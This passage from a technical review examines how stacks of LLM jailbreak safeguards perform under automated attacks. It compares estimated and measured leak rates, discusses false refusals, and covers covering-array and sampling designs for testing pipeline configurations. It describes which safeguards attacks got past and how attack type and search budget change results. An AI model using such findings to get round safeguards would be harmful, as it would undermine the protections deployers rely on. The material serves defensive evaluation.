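The estimate counts a behaviour as a leak only if it got past every member of the stack when each was attacked separately. Because it compares the members behaviour by behaviour, it accounts for some behaviours being easier to elicit than others, unlike an estimate that multiplies the members' leak rates.

| Stack | Estimated leak rate | Measured leak rate | Best single member |
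|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| Filter + token check | 65.3% | 72.3% | 72.0% |
| Two probes | 67.3% | 74.7% | 72.7% |
| One probe + refusal prompt | 67.0% | 75.7% | 73.0% |
| Token check + aggregator | 59.0% | 65.7% | 64.7% |

The full stack's protection comes almost entirely from the guard model. The full stack leaked on seven of 300 attempts against an estimate of five, but these counts are too small to compare. The other six safeguards alone leaked on 57.3% of attempts, ten percentage points more than estimated.

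Vicuna leaked on 74% of attempts with no safeguard, and the best of the six, the aggregator, lowered this only to 64.7%. None of the four pairs leaked less than its better member alone, so a deployer who had one of these safeguards and added its partner could have increased computation and false refusals without reducing leaks.

### Two attacks on an unprotected model

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between estimated and measured leaks to interactions between the safeguards. One of their own controls suggests a simpler explanation. They ran the search three times against Vicuna with no safeguard, and the correlation between the results of any two runs averaged only 0.62. The search is partly random, so it succeeds on some behaviours in one run and fails on them in the next. With a leak rate of 74%, the share of behaviours that leak in both of two runs is

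$$0.74^2 + 0.62 \times 0.74 \times 0.26 \approx 0.67$$

Requiring success in two separate attacks therefore lowers the figure from 74% to 67%, even with no safeguard to get past. The estimates for the four pairs were too low by about the same amount, 6.7 to 8.7 points. Six attacks would all succeed on fewer behaviours than two would, so a larger shortfall is also expected for the six-member stack. Labelling errors lower the estimate further, because it excludes any leak that the judge mislabels as safe in even one of the six attacks. So the leak results show that combining scores this way makes a stack look safer than it is, but they are weak evidence that the safeguards interfered with one another.

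The control was meant for a different question, whether particular safeguards share weaknesses. When safeguards were attacked separately, the correlations between pairs, excluding those with the guard model, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. In the control, two attacks on an unprotected model correlated about as closely, so these correlations alone don't show that the safeguards share weaknesses. The highest correlation between safeguards was only 0.026 above the control's average, and the control varied from 0.56 to 0.66 between runs.

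Most of the agreement comes from some behaviours being easier to elicit than others. The average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171 after adjusting for how often unprotected Vicuna produced each behaviour. This resembles the difficulty argument from research on redundant software, except that here much of the difficulty comes from the base model and the list of behaviours, so it would remain whichever safeguards the deployer chose.

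The unprotected model was also a useful comparison when every safeguard received the same 800 prompts. The improbable-text filter and one of the probes had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts and both passed on Vicuna's own answers. The correlation was therefore not evidence that they shared weaknesses. The guard model blocked 786 of the 800. A test of the whole pipeline can also hide the fact that a safeguard blocks nothing, unless the testers count guard blocks and model refusals separately, as Zhang and colleagues did.

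### Harmless requests that only the stack refuses

False refusals give better evidence of interference, because measuring them involves no search and the rates were the same in all three repetitions. The main test used 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful behaviours. Vicuna alone refused 8% of them. With one safeguard added, the rate ranged from 8% for the filter or the token check to 39% for the refusal prompt. Tested one at a time, the seven safeguards refused 60 different prompts between them.

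If all seven safeguards only blocked requests or passed them unchanged, the stack would refuse exactly the 60 requests that at least one safeguard had refused alone. It refused 83, those 60 and 23 others.

The refusal prompt and the aggregator are the likely cause, because both change what Vicuna reads. For example, a user might ask how a museum should display an old grenade. With only the refusal prompt, Vicuna might still answer, because the question is clearly about a museum. With only the aggregator, Vicuna reads four garbled copies of the question. It might refuse one and answer three, so the user gets an answer. In the stack, Vicuna reads the garbled copies after an instruction that encourages refusals. It might then refuse three of the four, and the aggregator would return a refusal.

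The other results fit this explanation. The filter, the token check and the probes read the original request in the stack, as they do alone, so they should not block anything new. The effect doesn't require the guard model either, because the stack without it refused 82% of the harmless prompts against an estimate of 56%. The explanation remains untested, though, because none of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled contained both the refusal prompt and the aggregator. They suggest that the probes may also react to activations that other safeguards have altered, but this is hard to reconcile with the order they describe, in which the probes run first.

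Treating the seven refusal rates as independent would have predicted 81%, which is nearly right only by accident. Each rate includes the 8% of prompts that Vicuna refuses with no safeguard, so the calculation counts those refusals seven times. Counting them once lowers the prediction to about 68%. The safeguards' own refusals therefore overlap somewhat, which should make a stack refuse fewer prompts than independence predicts, but the 23 new refusals more than offset that reduction.

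The stack would probably refuse far less than 83% of ordinary traffic, since these prompts were written to resemble harmful ones. One of the probes, whose threshold was set to block 1% of general instructions, blocked 26% of these prompts. On 400 harmless prompts from a separate benchmark of excessive refusal, the estimated refusal rate was 90%, and the stack refused 398 (99.5%). Both rates are so close to the maximum that the difference between them is weak evidence about interactions.

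### A second model and a second kind of attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment with Llama-2-7B-chat, which refuses much more readily. It leaked on 14.7% of attempts with no safeguard. The six-member stack leaked on 6.3%, compared with an estimate of 1.3%, and its best member alone leaked on 5.3%. The estimate was again too low, but chance probably played a large part here too. By the same formula, two attacks on the unprotected model would both succeed on only about 6% of behaviours.

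The full stack did not leak once in 300 attempts on Llama-2. It also refused every harmless prompt, as predicted, but Llama-2 refused half of those prompts without any safeguard, so this was a weak test of the prediction.

On the same 800 prompts, one probe blocked 514 and the token check blocked 295. The probe barely changed how often harmful answers got through, because Llama-2 would have refused nearly all of the prompts the probe blocked. More of the prompts the token check blocked would have produced harmful answers, so a deployer who compared only the number of blocked prompts would have kept the less useful safeguard. Karne found that guards for Gemma also tended to block prompts the model would have refused.

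The guard model had seemed by far the strongest safeguard, but its score depended on the kind of attack. On Vicuna, its leak rate was 3% under the first kind and 19% under a second. The second attack tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per behaviour, compared with 720 for the first. The other six safeguards leaked far less under the second attack, possibly because it tried fewer prompts, but that can't be why the guard model leaked more.

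The ranking also changed. The refusal prompt had made no measurable difference to leaks under the first attack, but it had the lowest leak rate under the second, at 7%. The guard model may have stopped few attacks of the second kind that would otherwise have worked. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of these attacks failed against the guard model, but 78% failed against Vicuna with no safeguard.

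The search budget also limits what the low leak rates can show. In one repetition, unprotected Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 15% of the prompts found by attacking it directly, but to 42% of those found by attacking it through the aggregator. The direct search had evidently stopped well short of the highest rate possible. A stack that leaked on none of 300 attempts might likewise have leaked under a longer search.

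The labels are uncertain too. Two automated judges agreed on 78% to 87% of sampled responses from Vicuna, and their agreement beyond chance was only fair to moderate. One of the researchers labelled 618 responses, most chosen because they were difficult for the main judge to classify. The researcher labelled 494 of them harmful, compared with the judge's 402. Using the researcher's labels where available raised the leak rates of individual safeguards by up to 6 points. Differences of a few points between the weaker safeguards therefore mean little, but errors of this size could not produce the guard model's reduction from 74% to 3%.

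Both base models have 7 billion parameters and date from 2023, and Alotaibi and Ahmed do not claim that the results hold for larger models or commercial systems.

### When the safeguards only block

A simpler pipeline can be predictable from its parts. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, put a guard called Jev in front of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model. They stored one model response and Jev's scores for each of 970 prompts, then used these records to work out what each configuration would do. With Jev as an input guard, the share of harmful prompts that the model answered fell from 73.2% to 2.4%. False refusals rose from 3 to 27 of 250 harmless prompts, because Jev blocked 24 in addition to the 3 that the model already refused.

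Even multiplying the two components' failure rates gives a close estimate here. Jev missed 22 of the 720 harmful prompts (3.1%), and the model alone answered 73.2% of all 720, which predicts about 16 answers from the pipeline, compared with the actual 17. The estimate is close partly because the model refuses so few harmful prompts. If it had answered every prompt that Jev missed, the total would still have been only 22, so overlap between the two components' failures could not have made the estimate much worse.

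This agreement is not evidence against interference, because all the configurations used the same stored responses. Reusing stored responses is sound for a guard that only blocks, but it would have missed the 23 extra refusals in the seven-member stack, which occurred because the safeguards changed the responses.

Safeguards that change the response can also create new leaks. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a study of defences for models that read images, stacked two published methods, one of which has the model answer several rewordings of a request and takes a vote. It reports that adding the second method reduced leaks from 72% to 55% and left false refusals at 64%. The stack stopped 25 behaviours that had leaked, but 8 that had not leaked before now did. Some of the eight may be due to chance, since repeated runs of a related configuration varied by about 20 points. If the safeguards had only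 filtered a fixed set of responses, no new leaks could have appeared.

### Results from newer and stronger systems

Stacks of better guards gain more from a second layer than the pairs around Vicuna did. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) measured combinations of 15 defences end to end. On two older models, a pair of input guards reduced the success of five attacks by an average of 82.3%, and a pair of output guards by 83.7%. All four guards together reduced it by 94.6%.

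Multiplying the shares of the original successes that each pair let through gives a prediction that 2.9% would remain. In fact 5.4% remained, nearly twice the prediction but only a third of what either pair left on its own. The prediction is rough because the percentages are averages over several attacks and two models.

A filter for improbable text and a small guard did better together than multiplication predicts. The filter alone reduced attack success by 19.2%, and the guard alone reduced it by 54.0%. Multiplication predicts a combined reduction of 62.8%, but the measured reduction was 69.6%. Littlewood and Miller's model allows this when each component does well where the other does badly.

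The order of the components can matter too. Two changes to the prompt reduced attack success by 12.1% and 18.1% when applied separately, so multiplication predicts a 28.0% reduction for both together. The measured reduction was 21.9% in one order and 30.5% in the other. A formula that uses only the two separate scores would give the same prediction for either order, so it could not match both results.

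The safeguards in this experiment interfered much less with ordinary use than the seven-member stack did. The input guards lowered a score for the quality of ordinary answers by 7.0% and the output guards by 7.4%, but the combination lowered it by only 7.8%, so most of the loss overlapped. Luo and Han then tried three combinations on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. These reduced attack success by 85% to 100% but raised false refusals on 250 harmless prompts from zero to between 1.2% and 8.0%. The largest combination had five guards and one change to the prompt, so it lacked the pairing of two response-changing safeguards that probably caused the extra refusals with Vicuna.

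These results don't show how well the combinations would withstand an attacker who studied them. Luo and Han selected the attacks by how well they worked on unprotected models, and acknowledge that this may have excluded attacks aimed at particular defences. They also chose the best defences at each stage before combining stages, and note that defences that do poorly alone might work well together.

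Token use also added up predictably in *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026), which tested four safeguards for an agent's stored memories on harmless conversations with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. One safeguard increased token use by 1.5%, another by 3.0%, and the other two not at all. All four together increased it by 4.5%, with no detectable loss of accuracy. However, two of the four never blocked anything, so the safeguards had little opportunity to interact.

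Assembly still caused a failure that no component test would have found. When Bhowmik first wrapped the safeguards around one another, one of them could no longer reach the memory store and crashed on every question. The crashes made the fault obvious, and Bhowmik fixed it before the main runs. Bhowmik warns that a silent failure of the same kind could have looked like a valid result. For instance, a safeguard that received no memories, and so blocked none, would appear to have no false refusals.

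The strongest system with published results of this kind is Anthropic's. *Constitutional Classifiers++* averages the scores of a probe on the base model's activations and a separate classifier. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, this combination let through far fewer attacks than either component alone. It also outperformed a combination of two classifiers, whose scores were more closely correlated than those of the probe and the classifier. The researchers chose the weights for each average using the same test data, which may slightly inflate the combinations' results, although equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the classifier.

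In this combination, a high score from one component does not block an exchange if the other's score is low enough. The researchers set each combination's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of a sample of ordinary conversations. Adding a component could not raise the refusal rate on that sample, although it can in a stack where any member can block. The final system, which uses the probe to decide what the classifier should examine, flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a month-long trial on production traffic. Anthropic has not published an estimate from the component scores to compare with these results.

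## Counting configurations and covering their combinations

Each experiment on assembled stacks measured only a few configurations. A deployer who is still choosing components has many more to consider, because the options multiply. Suppose the shortlist has 4 base models, 3 retrievers, 4 settings for the number of documents, 5 templates, 3 input guards, 3 output guards, 3 thresholds for the input guard and 2 temperatures (a temperature controls how much a model's answers vary between runs). The number of configurations is

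$$4 \times 3 \times 4 \times 5 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 = 12{,}960$$

and 500 test prompts on each would take 6.48 million runs. At five seconds per run, one after another, the test would last just over a year.

If the guards only block, the deployer can reduce the work by storing the answers and reusing them for every choice of guard and threshold, as Cognetti and Krishnamachari did with Jev. The other five choices still make 480 configurations, which require 240,000 answers. Stored answers also can't be reused for any safeguard that changes the answers, so most deployers will have to test a selection of configurations.

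### Covering every pair

Software testers have the same problem, and many of them use covering arrays. They call each thing that can vary, such as the model, a factor. A covering array is a list of configurations in which every combination of values of any t factors appears at least once. When t = 2, the array is called pairwise. Here is a pairwise array for three factors with two values each. The keyword retriever matches words and the vector retriever matches meanings.

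| Configuration | Model | Retriever | Input guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Keyword | Off |
| 2 | A | Vector | On |
| 3 | B | Keyword | On |
| 4 | B | Vector | Off |

Any two columns of the array contain all four combinations of their values. Each model appears with both retrievers and with the guard on and off, and each retriever also appears with the guard on and off. There are 12 pairs of values, and each configuration contains three of them, so four configurations is the minimum. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) use a table of the same shape for two operating systems, two processors and two network protocols. The array leaves out half of the eight possible configurations, including model B with the vector retriever and the guard on.

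The saving is much larger with more factors, because one configuration of the eight-factor pipeline contains 28 pairs. Multiplying the numbers of values for every two factors and adding the results gives 316 pairs to cover. A pairwise array needs at least 20 configurations, because the templates and models alone form 5 × 4 = 20 combinations and each configuration contains only one of them. A three-way array needs at least 5 × 4 × 4 = 80, because it has to include every combination of template, model and document count.

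Actual arrays are often somewhat larger than the minimum. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, describe a device with 20 inputs that take 10 values each, which has 10²⁰ possible combinations. A pairwise array for it needs at least 100 tests, and one tool produced an array with 180. The size of an array grows only logarithmically with the number of factors. Adding a ninth factor with three values to the pipeline would triple the number of configurations, but the minimum for a pairwise array would still be 20.

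### Settings that have no effect together

Some combinations make no sense, such as a threshold for a guard that is switched off. A tester who ignores this can lose coverage without noticing. Suppose the small example has a fourth factor, the guard's threshold, and a tool produces this array:

| Configuration | Model | Retriever | Input guard | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Keyword | Off | Low |
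| 2 | A | Vector | On | High |
| 3 | B | Keyword | On | High |
| 4 | B | Vector | Off | High |
| 5 | B | Vector | On | Low |

The five configurations nominally cover all 24 pairs, but the threshold has no effect in configurations 1 and 4, where the guard is off. Configuration 1 is the only one that combines the low threshold with model A or with the keyword retriever, so neither combination is tested with the guard on. Adding a sixth configuration, with model A, the keyword retriever, the guard on and the low threshold, covers both. Because the threshold matters only when the guard is on, the number of distinct configurations falls from 16 to 12, but the size of the smallest array rises from five to six.

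Suppose one of the three input-guard options in the larger example is to have no guard. The number of distinct configurations falls to 10,080, but the minimum is still 20, because each of the five templates must appear once without a guard and once with each threshold. *Efficient Heuristics and Exact Methods for Pairwise Interaction Sampling* (2025) defines coverage as requiring only the combinations that occur in some valid configuration.

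Medeiros, Kästner and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparison of 10 Sampling Algorithms for Configurable Systems*, found that accounting for constraints made the analysis so slow that they could not use three-way or four-way arrays. Their systems had many more options than a typical pipeline, though, and a deployer with eight factors could list the constraints by hand.

### How many factors a software fault involves

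A pairwise array is certain to trigger a fault only if the fault depends on at most two values. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo checked how often this is true in 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and in earlier studies. In the NASA system, a single value triggered 67% of the failures, combinations of at most two triggered 93%, and combinations of at most three triggered 98%. Pairwise testing could have detected the faults behind 97% of 109 medical device recalls, and the most complex fault required four conditions. In early releases of a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions were enough to trigger more than 70% of failures, and no failure required more than six.

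Kuhn and colleagues also review a test of planning software for the Deep Space 1 spacecraft, where pairwise testing did less well. It found over 80% of the flaws in the plans, but only about half of the engine and interface faults.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this pattern the interaction rule. Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering all four-way to six-way combinations for strong assurance, but says this does not guarantee finding every defect. For the example pipeline, a four-way array would need at least 240 configurations, and a six-way array at least 2,160, which is a sixth of all possible configurations.

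These figures come mostly from reported failures. A fault that needs eight particular settings seldom occurs, so it is seldom reported. The medical figure also leaves out 233 recalls whose records had too little detail. Kacker and Kuhn wrote in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* that no reported failure had involved more than six variables. But Medeiros and colleagues found faults that required setting up to seven options.

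Testing every configuration avoids the reporting problem. *Test them all, is it worth it?* (2017) describes such a test of JHipster, a generator for web applications. After removing some less useful options, the researchers ran all 26,256 configurations, which took 4,376 hours of computing time. A sample of 126 configurations, about 0.5%, would have been enough to find every fault. Building the software that assembled and tested each configuration took eight person-months, and a smaller sample would still have required much of that work.

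Medeiros and colleagues compared ten ways of choosing configurations on 135 known faults in 24 C programs. Every method's sample exposed more than 66% of the faults. Almost 84% of the faults depended on only one or two options. Larger samples exposed more faults, but the most efficient method in many situations was to test only two configurations, with every option on and with every option off. This method misses any fault that needs one option on and another off. They describe one such fault in an image library, which turning off one option at a time would have exposed.

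### From faults to leak rates

Medeiros and colleagues counted a fault as detected if the sample contained a configuration in which it occurs, assuming that a suitable test would then reveal it. That assumption is reasonable for a compilation error, which appears every time. A leak rate is harder to interpret, because every configuration may have one, and several components affect it.

In a 20-configuration array for the example pipeline, each template is paired with each model exactly once. Suppose the configuration with the third template and the second model leaks on 6% of harmful requests. That configuration also contains 27 other pairs, and no other configuration has the same template and model, so the deployer can't tell whether that pair caused the leaks. A configuration with no observed leaks may still leak. If its true rate were 0.1%, a test with 500 harmful requests would find no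 leaks about 61% of the time.

A strong guard can also hide the effects of other components. The guard model around Vicuna left so few leaks that, in any stack that included it, an interaction between two other safeguards would have been hard to see in the leak rate. If one of the example's three input guards were that strong, and each guard appeared equally often, about a third of the template and model pairs would be tested only with that guard. Testers would see those effects if they recorded the model's answers before the output guard and ran the model even when the input guard blocked the input.

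Covering arrays are more useful for failures that are large or happen every time. They would probably have caught the crash that occurred when Bhowmik first wrapped one memory safeguard around another. They might also have helped Alotaibi and Ahmed check whether the refusal prompt and the aggregator together caused the extra refusals in their seven-safeguard stack. Six configurations can cover every pair of on and off settings for seven safeguards, and at least one of the six would have had both the prompt and the aggregator switched on.

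The tested values also have to represent the untested ones. Kuhn and colleagues divide a continuous input into classes and assume that all values in a class behave alike. A deployer can make a similar assumption about thresholds, since a threshold between two tested ones will block an intermediate share of requests. No similar assumption holds for templates, so a deployer who tests five wordings learns little about a sixth. Kuhn and colleagues also say that the method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events, which would include agents and long conversations.

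### Designs that estimate effects

Deployers often start from a baseline configuration and change one factor at a time. In the example, this takes 20 configurations, the baseline and one for each of the 19 other values. The advantage over a covering array of the same size is that each configuration differs from the baseline in only one factor, so the deployer knows what caused any large difference in the results. But these configurations include only 161 of the 316 pairs. In the missing 155, both values differ from the baseline, and these are the pairs in which an interaction would appear.

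A fractional factorial design changes several factors at once and still estimates their separate effects, but it confounds some effects, meaning that they cannot be distinguished in the results. The four-configuration table above is both a covering array and a design of this kind. Suppose the guard blocks nothing and every configuration leaks on 2% of harmful requests, except that model B leaks on 10% when it uses the vector retriever. In the table, the two configurations with the guard on would each leak at 2%, while the two with it off would leak at 2% and 10%, an average of 6%. The guard would therefore appear to prevent two-thirds of the leaks. Testing all eight configurations would give an average of 4% with the guard on or off.

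The mistake occurs because the design confounds the guard's effect with the interaction between the model and the retriever. Separating every main effect and pairwise interaction in the larger example takes at least 175 configurations, because there are one baseline, 19 main effects and 155 interactions to estimate. The table compares the options, each at its minimum size.

| Design | Configurations | Runs with 500 prompts | Main limitation |
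|---|---|---|---|
| One change at a time | 20 | 10,000 | Leaves out 155 of 316 pairs |
| Pairwise covering array | 20 | 10,000 | Some pairs appear only once |
| Three-way covering array | 80 | 40,000 | Each pair appears at least four times, but causes may still be mixed |
| All main effects and pairwise interactions | 175 | 87,500 | Assumes that larger interactions are negligible |
| Every configuration | 12,960 | 6,480,000 | Cost |

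### Experiments on retrieval pipelines

Recent experiments on retrieval pipelines show how these designs perform, although they measure answer quality, not safety. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (Chong, 2026) tested all 16 on and off combinations of four features with 24 questions and two models. The first feature, a completeness check, looks for missing parts of an answer and searches again. The others find relevant sections through a document's table of contents, retrieve neighbouring passages, and split a question into several searches. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

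Adding up the four features' separate effects would have overstated their combined effect. Individually, the features raised the baseline score of 3.60 by 0.02, 0.18, 0.71 and 0.29 points, which would give 4.80 for all four together, but the actual score was 4.35. The table of contents added about 0.30 points without the completeness check but only about 0.06 with it, averaged over the settings of the other two features.

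From Chong's averages, we can also work out what half of the experiment would have found. In the eight configurations with an even number of features on, the four features have the same order of usefulness as in the full experiment, and each main effect is within 0.09 points of its full value. But most of the overlap between the completeness check and the table of contents is missing. Having one of these two features on reduces the benefit of the other by 0.24 points in the full experiment but by only 0.09 in the half experiment, because the half experiment confounds this interaction with the one between the other two features, which partly cancels it.

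The overlap may be due to chance, because it was the only one of 11 interactions whose 95% interval excluded zero. None of the interactions among three or four features was distinguishable from zero, which fits the interaction rule, though 24 questions are too few to detect small interactions. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components and found that a statistical model with pairwise interactions overfitted the results, so even an experiment that covers every combination can be too small to estimate those interactions. One component alone scored 0.284 on question answering, while all five together scored 0.210.

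Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) describe the closest published case to the example pipeline in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*. Their retrieval pipeline has eight factors and 30,720 configurations, and they estimated that testing all of them would cost about $600,000 in model calls. Instead, they used a computer search to choose a set of 242 that would make their statistical model's estimates as precise as possible overall. The statistical model had 232 quantities to estimate, only 10 fewer than the number of configurations chosen.

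Levy and colleagues ran 167 configurations. They dropped 63 because an early test suggested that one way of enriching the documents did not help, and another 12 failed. Their main planned test concerned faithfulness, which is how well the retrieved text supports an answer. The test required estimating all the pairwise interactions together, and the 113 configurations available for it were too few. A design close to its minimum size can therefore lose its main result when some runs fail. They then tested all 20 combinations of two factors that seemed to interact. Ten differed by at least two percentage points from what the separate effects predicted, although the interaction explained little of the overall variation. A deployer who suspects that a particular pair interacts could do the same, with far fewer runs than estimating every interaction would take.

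Adding separate gains overestimated the improvement in retrieval quality here too. The three largest gains predicted an increase of 46.6%, but a pipeline with all three changes achieved 17.2%. That pipeline also differed from the baseline in other ways, so overlap among the three changes may not explain the whole shortfall. For faithfulness, the separate gains predicted an increase of 28%, and the best pipeline achieved 32%. Picking the best of many pipelines favours a high result, so this is weaker evidence that the gains add up than it seems.

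A factor that the deployer doesn't test can also change which pipeline is best. Levy and colleagues compared four pipelines. A simple one had the best retrieval quality on collections of 5,000 and 15,000 documents, but a more elaborate one did better from 25,000 documents onwards and led the simple one by 13.7% at 200,000. A deployer who tested every combination of components on a small collection could therefore still choose the wrong pipeline for a large one.

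### Combinatorial tests of safety

Published safety tests have mostly applied these methods to the wording of requests. *ASTRAL* (2025) combines categories of harm, writing styles and persuasion techniques, and proposes combinatorial testing for choosing a smaller set of requests. No published study seems to have used a covering array to choose the components of a pipeline and then measured the pipeline's leak rate.

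*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on six models, using eight features of harmful requests. It compared a four-way combinatorial sample with a random sample and with a search that used earlier failures to choose later requests. The combinatorial and random samples found similar numbers of failures. On average, the search's requests produced failures at 2.2 times the rate of the best alternative, but the search could miss some kinds of failure. On Mistral 7B, it found examples of 82% of the kinds the researchers identified, compared with 90% for the combinatorial sample and 92% for the random one.

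The combinatorial sample may have had little advantage because failures were common. Depending on the model, 27% to 80% of the search's tests produced a failure, so even an unplanned sample would include many. A large random sample also includes most small combinations by chance. In the example pipeline, 20 random configurations would include any particular pair of template and model about 64% of the time, and 60 would include it about 95% of the time. A covering array is therefore most useful when the deployer can test only a few configurations and needs to cover every pair.

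## Estimating safety across configurations from a sample

The configurations in a covering array are chosen to cover every pair, so their average leak rate doesn't estimate the rate that any group of users will encounter. A company that sells an assistant and lets each customer choose the components would want the average leak rate across the configurations its customers run, or across all 12,960 that they could run. It can estimate either rate from a sample, but it has to choose which one before drawing the sample.

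Suppose customers use ten configurations. One handles 90% of harmful requests and leaks on 1% of them. The other nine handle the rest, and each leaks on 10%. The average leak rate weighted by use is then 1.9%, the share of configurations above a 5% limit is 90%, and the worst configuration leaks on 10%. The company needs the weighted average to predict how many harmful answers will go out, and the share above the limit to know how many of its configurations fail its own standard. It needs the worst rate to make a promise that holds for every customer.

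To estimate the weighted average, the company should draw configurations in proportion to the number of harmful requests they receive. Total traffic is easier to measure, but it gives the wrong weights if harmful requests make up a larger share of some customers' traffic than of others'. To estimate the share of configurations above a limit, the company should give every configuration the same chance of being drawn and run enough prompts on each one drawn to tell which side of the limit it falls on. A random sample is a poor way to find the worst configuration. If one of the 12,960 is far worse than the rest, a random sample of 299 would include it only 2.3% of the time.

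### Dividing the runs between configurations and prompts

A budget of 4,000 runs could pay for 400 prompts on each of 10 configurations, or 100 prompts on each of 40. Let σ_c be the standard deviation of the leak rate between configurations, and let σ_w² be the average of p(1 − p), where p is a configuration's leak rate. With C configurations and n prompts on each, the variance of the estimated average is

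$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{C} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Cn}$$

Suppose the leak rates average 5% with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Then σ_w² is 0.05 − 0.05² − 0.04² = 0.0459. The last term in the formula depends only on the total number of runs, so spreading the same runs over more configurations always makes the estimate more precise.

| Configurations | Prompts on each | Standard error |
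|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 1.3 points |
| 40 | 100 | 0.7 points |
| 400 | 10 | 0.4 points |
| 4,000 | 1 | 0.3 points |

With only 10 configurations, even an unlimited number of prompts would reduce the standard error only from 1.31 to 1.26 points.

Using one prompt per configuration is best on paper, but each configuration takes work to set up. If that work costs as much as s runs, the best number of prompts per configuration is

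$$n = \sqrt{s\,\sigma_w^2 / \sigma_c^2}$$

or about 54 when s is 100. Nobody knows σ_c in advance, but a small pilot gives a rough value.

These figures assume that the company picks configurations at random, draws fresh prompts for each one from the harmful requests it expects, and has a judge that labels every answer correctly. The last assumption can matter more than the sample size. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judge models rate 141 answers to prompts from a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated average. Another 29.1% came from judges disagreeing about particular answers or responding differently to the same instructions. Testing more prompts does not remove the error from relying on one judge. In this safety test and one other application,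 Messing found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

Using three judges and three versions of their instructions, instead of one of each, reduced the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design that repeated every call eight times cost 120 times as much and reduced the error by only 5% more. The wording of the instructions had almost no effect on its own (under 0.5%), but the answers stayed fixed throughout, so this result does not measure the effect of a pipeline's template.

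A deployer who runs out of prompts must write new ones or repeat old ones. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, give a method for dividing a budget between the two. On a coding benchmark, the method narrowed the confidence interval by a median of 30.6% compared with uniform random sampling of the same 1,100 outputs. They did not test it on leak rates, which are usually much closer to zero.

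### When a sample contains no failures

The 3/n rule used earlier, often called the rule of three, estimates how high the failure rate p could be if n independent tests produced no failures. The chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n.

If 1% of a pipeline's configurations are unsafe, the chance that a random sample of n includes no unsafe ones is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. A company that tests 299 random configurations and finds them all safe can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are unsafe.

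When the rule is used to estimate the share of unsafe configurations, the sample size is the number of configurations, not the number of runs, and the two are easy to confuse. If 10 random configurations produce no leaks in 4,000 runs, the average leak rate of those 10 is probably below 3/4,000, or 0.075%. But up to 26% of all configurations could still be unsafe, because the company has drawn only 10.

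Testing can also fail to show that a sampled configuration is unsafe. Suppose the limit is a 10% leak rate and each configuration faces 20 prompts. A configuration exactly at the limit produces at least one leak 88% of the time, but one with a 5% leak rate does so 64% of the time. Counting the leaks is not much more informative. If every configuration had a 5% leak rate, about 7.5% would still leak on three or more of their 20 prompts and appear over the limit. The company could use the 20 prompts as a screen and then run several hundred new ones on any configuration that looks doubtful.

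### Sampling by use and by risk

Stratified sampling divides the configurations into groups, samples each group separately, and averages the results, weighted by each group's share of use. Suppose configurations with a strong guard receive 90% of harmful requests and leak on 1%, while those with a weak guard receive 10% and leak on 20%. The overall leak rate is 2.9%. Dividing 4,000 runs in proportion to use gives the weak-guard group 400. If leak rates vary little within each group, the standard error of the overall estimate is 0.25 percentage points.

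Giving more runs to the group with less predictable outcomes makes the estimate more precise. Neyman allocation makes each group's share of the runs proportional to its share of use times the standard deviation of its outcomes. The weak group would get about 1,235 runs, and the standard error would fall to 0.20 points. If customers later move from one group to the other, the company can change the weights without new runs.

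The tester has to estimate the standard deviations first. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, describes a two-step procedure that runs every question a few times and then allocates the remaining budget according to the observed standard deviations. This can go badly wrong when leaks are rare. A group that leaks on 1% of requests has an 82% chance of producing no leaks in 20 pilot runs. If it produces none, its estimated standard deviation is zero and it gets no further runs. A simple precaution is to set a minimum number of runs for every group.

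*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) estimates each task's variability partly from the results on other tasks, which should make this kind of error less likely. On benchmarks with 8 to 64 runs per task, the method reduced the variance of the average score by 12.8% to 33.6% compared with dividing the runs equally among tasks. Those benchmarks tested capability, where pass rates near one half are common, so the gain for leak rates could be quite different.

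### How component scores can improve the sample

Component scores are useful for forming the groups. The company could put configurations with a high-scoring guard and a model that refuses readily in one group, and those with a weaker guard or a more permissive model in another. If the scores are misleading, the groups will be less uniform than expected and the estimate less precise. But the estimate will not be biased, because the weights come from use and the leak rates come from tests of whole pipelines.

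The company can also use the scores in the estimate itself. Let f_c be the leak rate predicted from component scores for configuration c, which costs nothing to calculate for all M configurations. Let y_c be the measured rate for each of the C configurations in an equal-probability random sample. The estimate of the average over all M configurations is then

$$\hat{L} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{\text{all } c} f_c \;+\; \frac{1}{C}\sum_{\text{sampled } c} (y_c - f_c)$$

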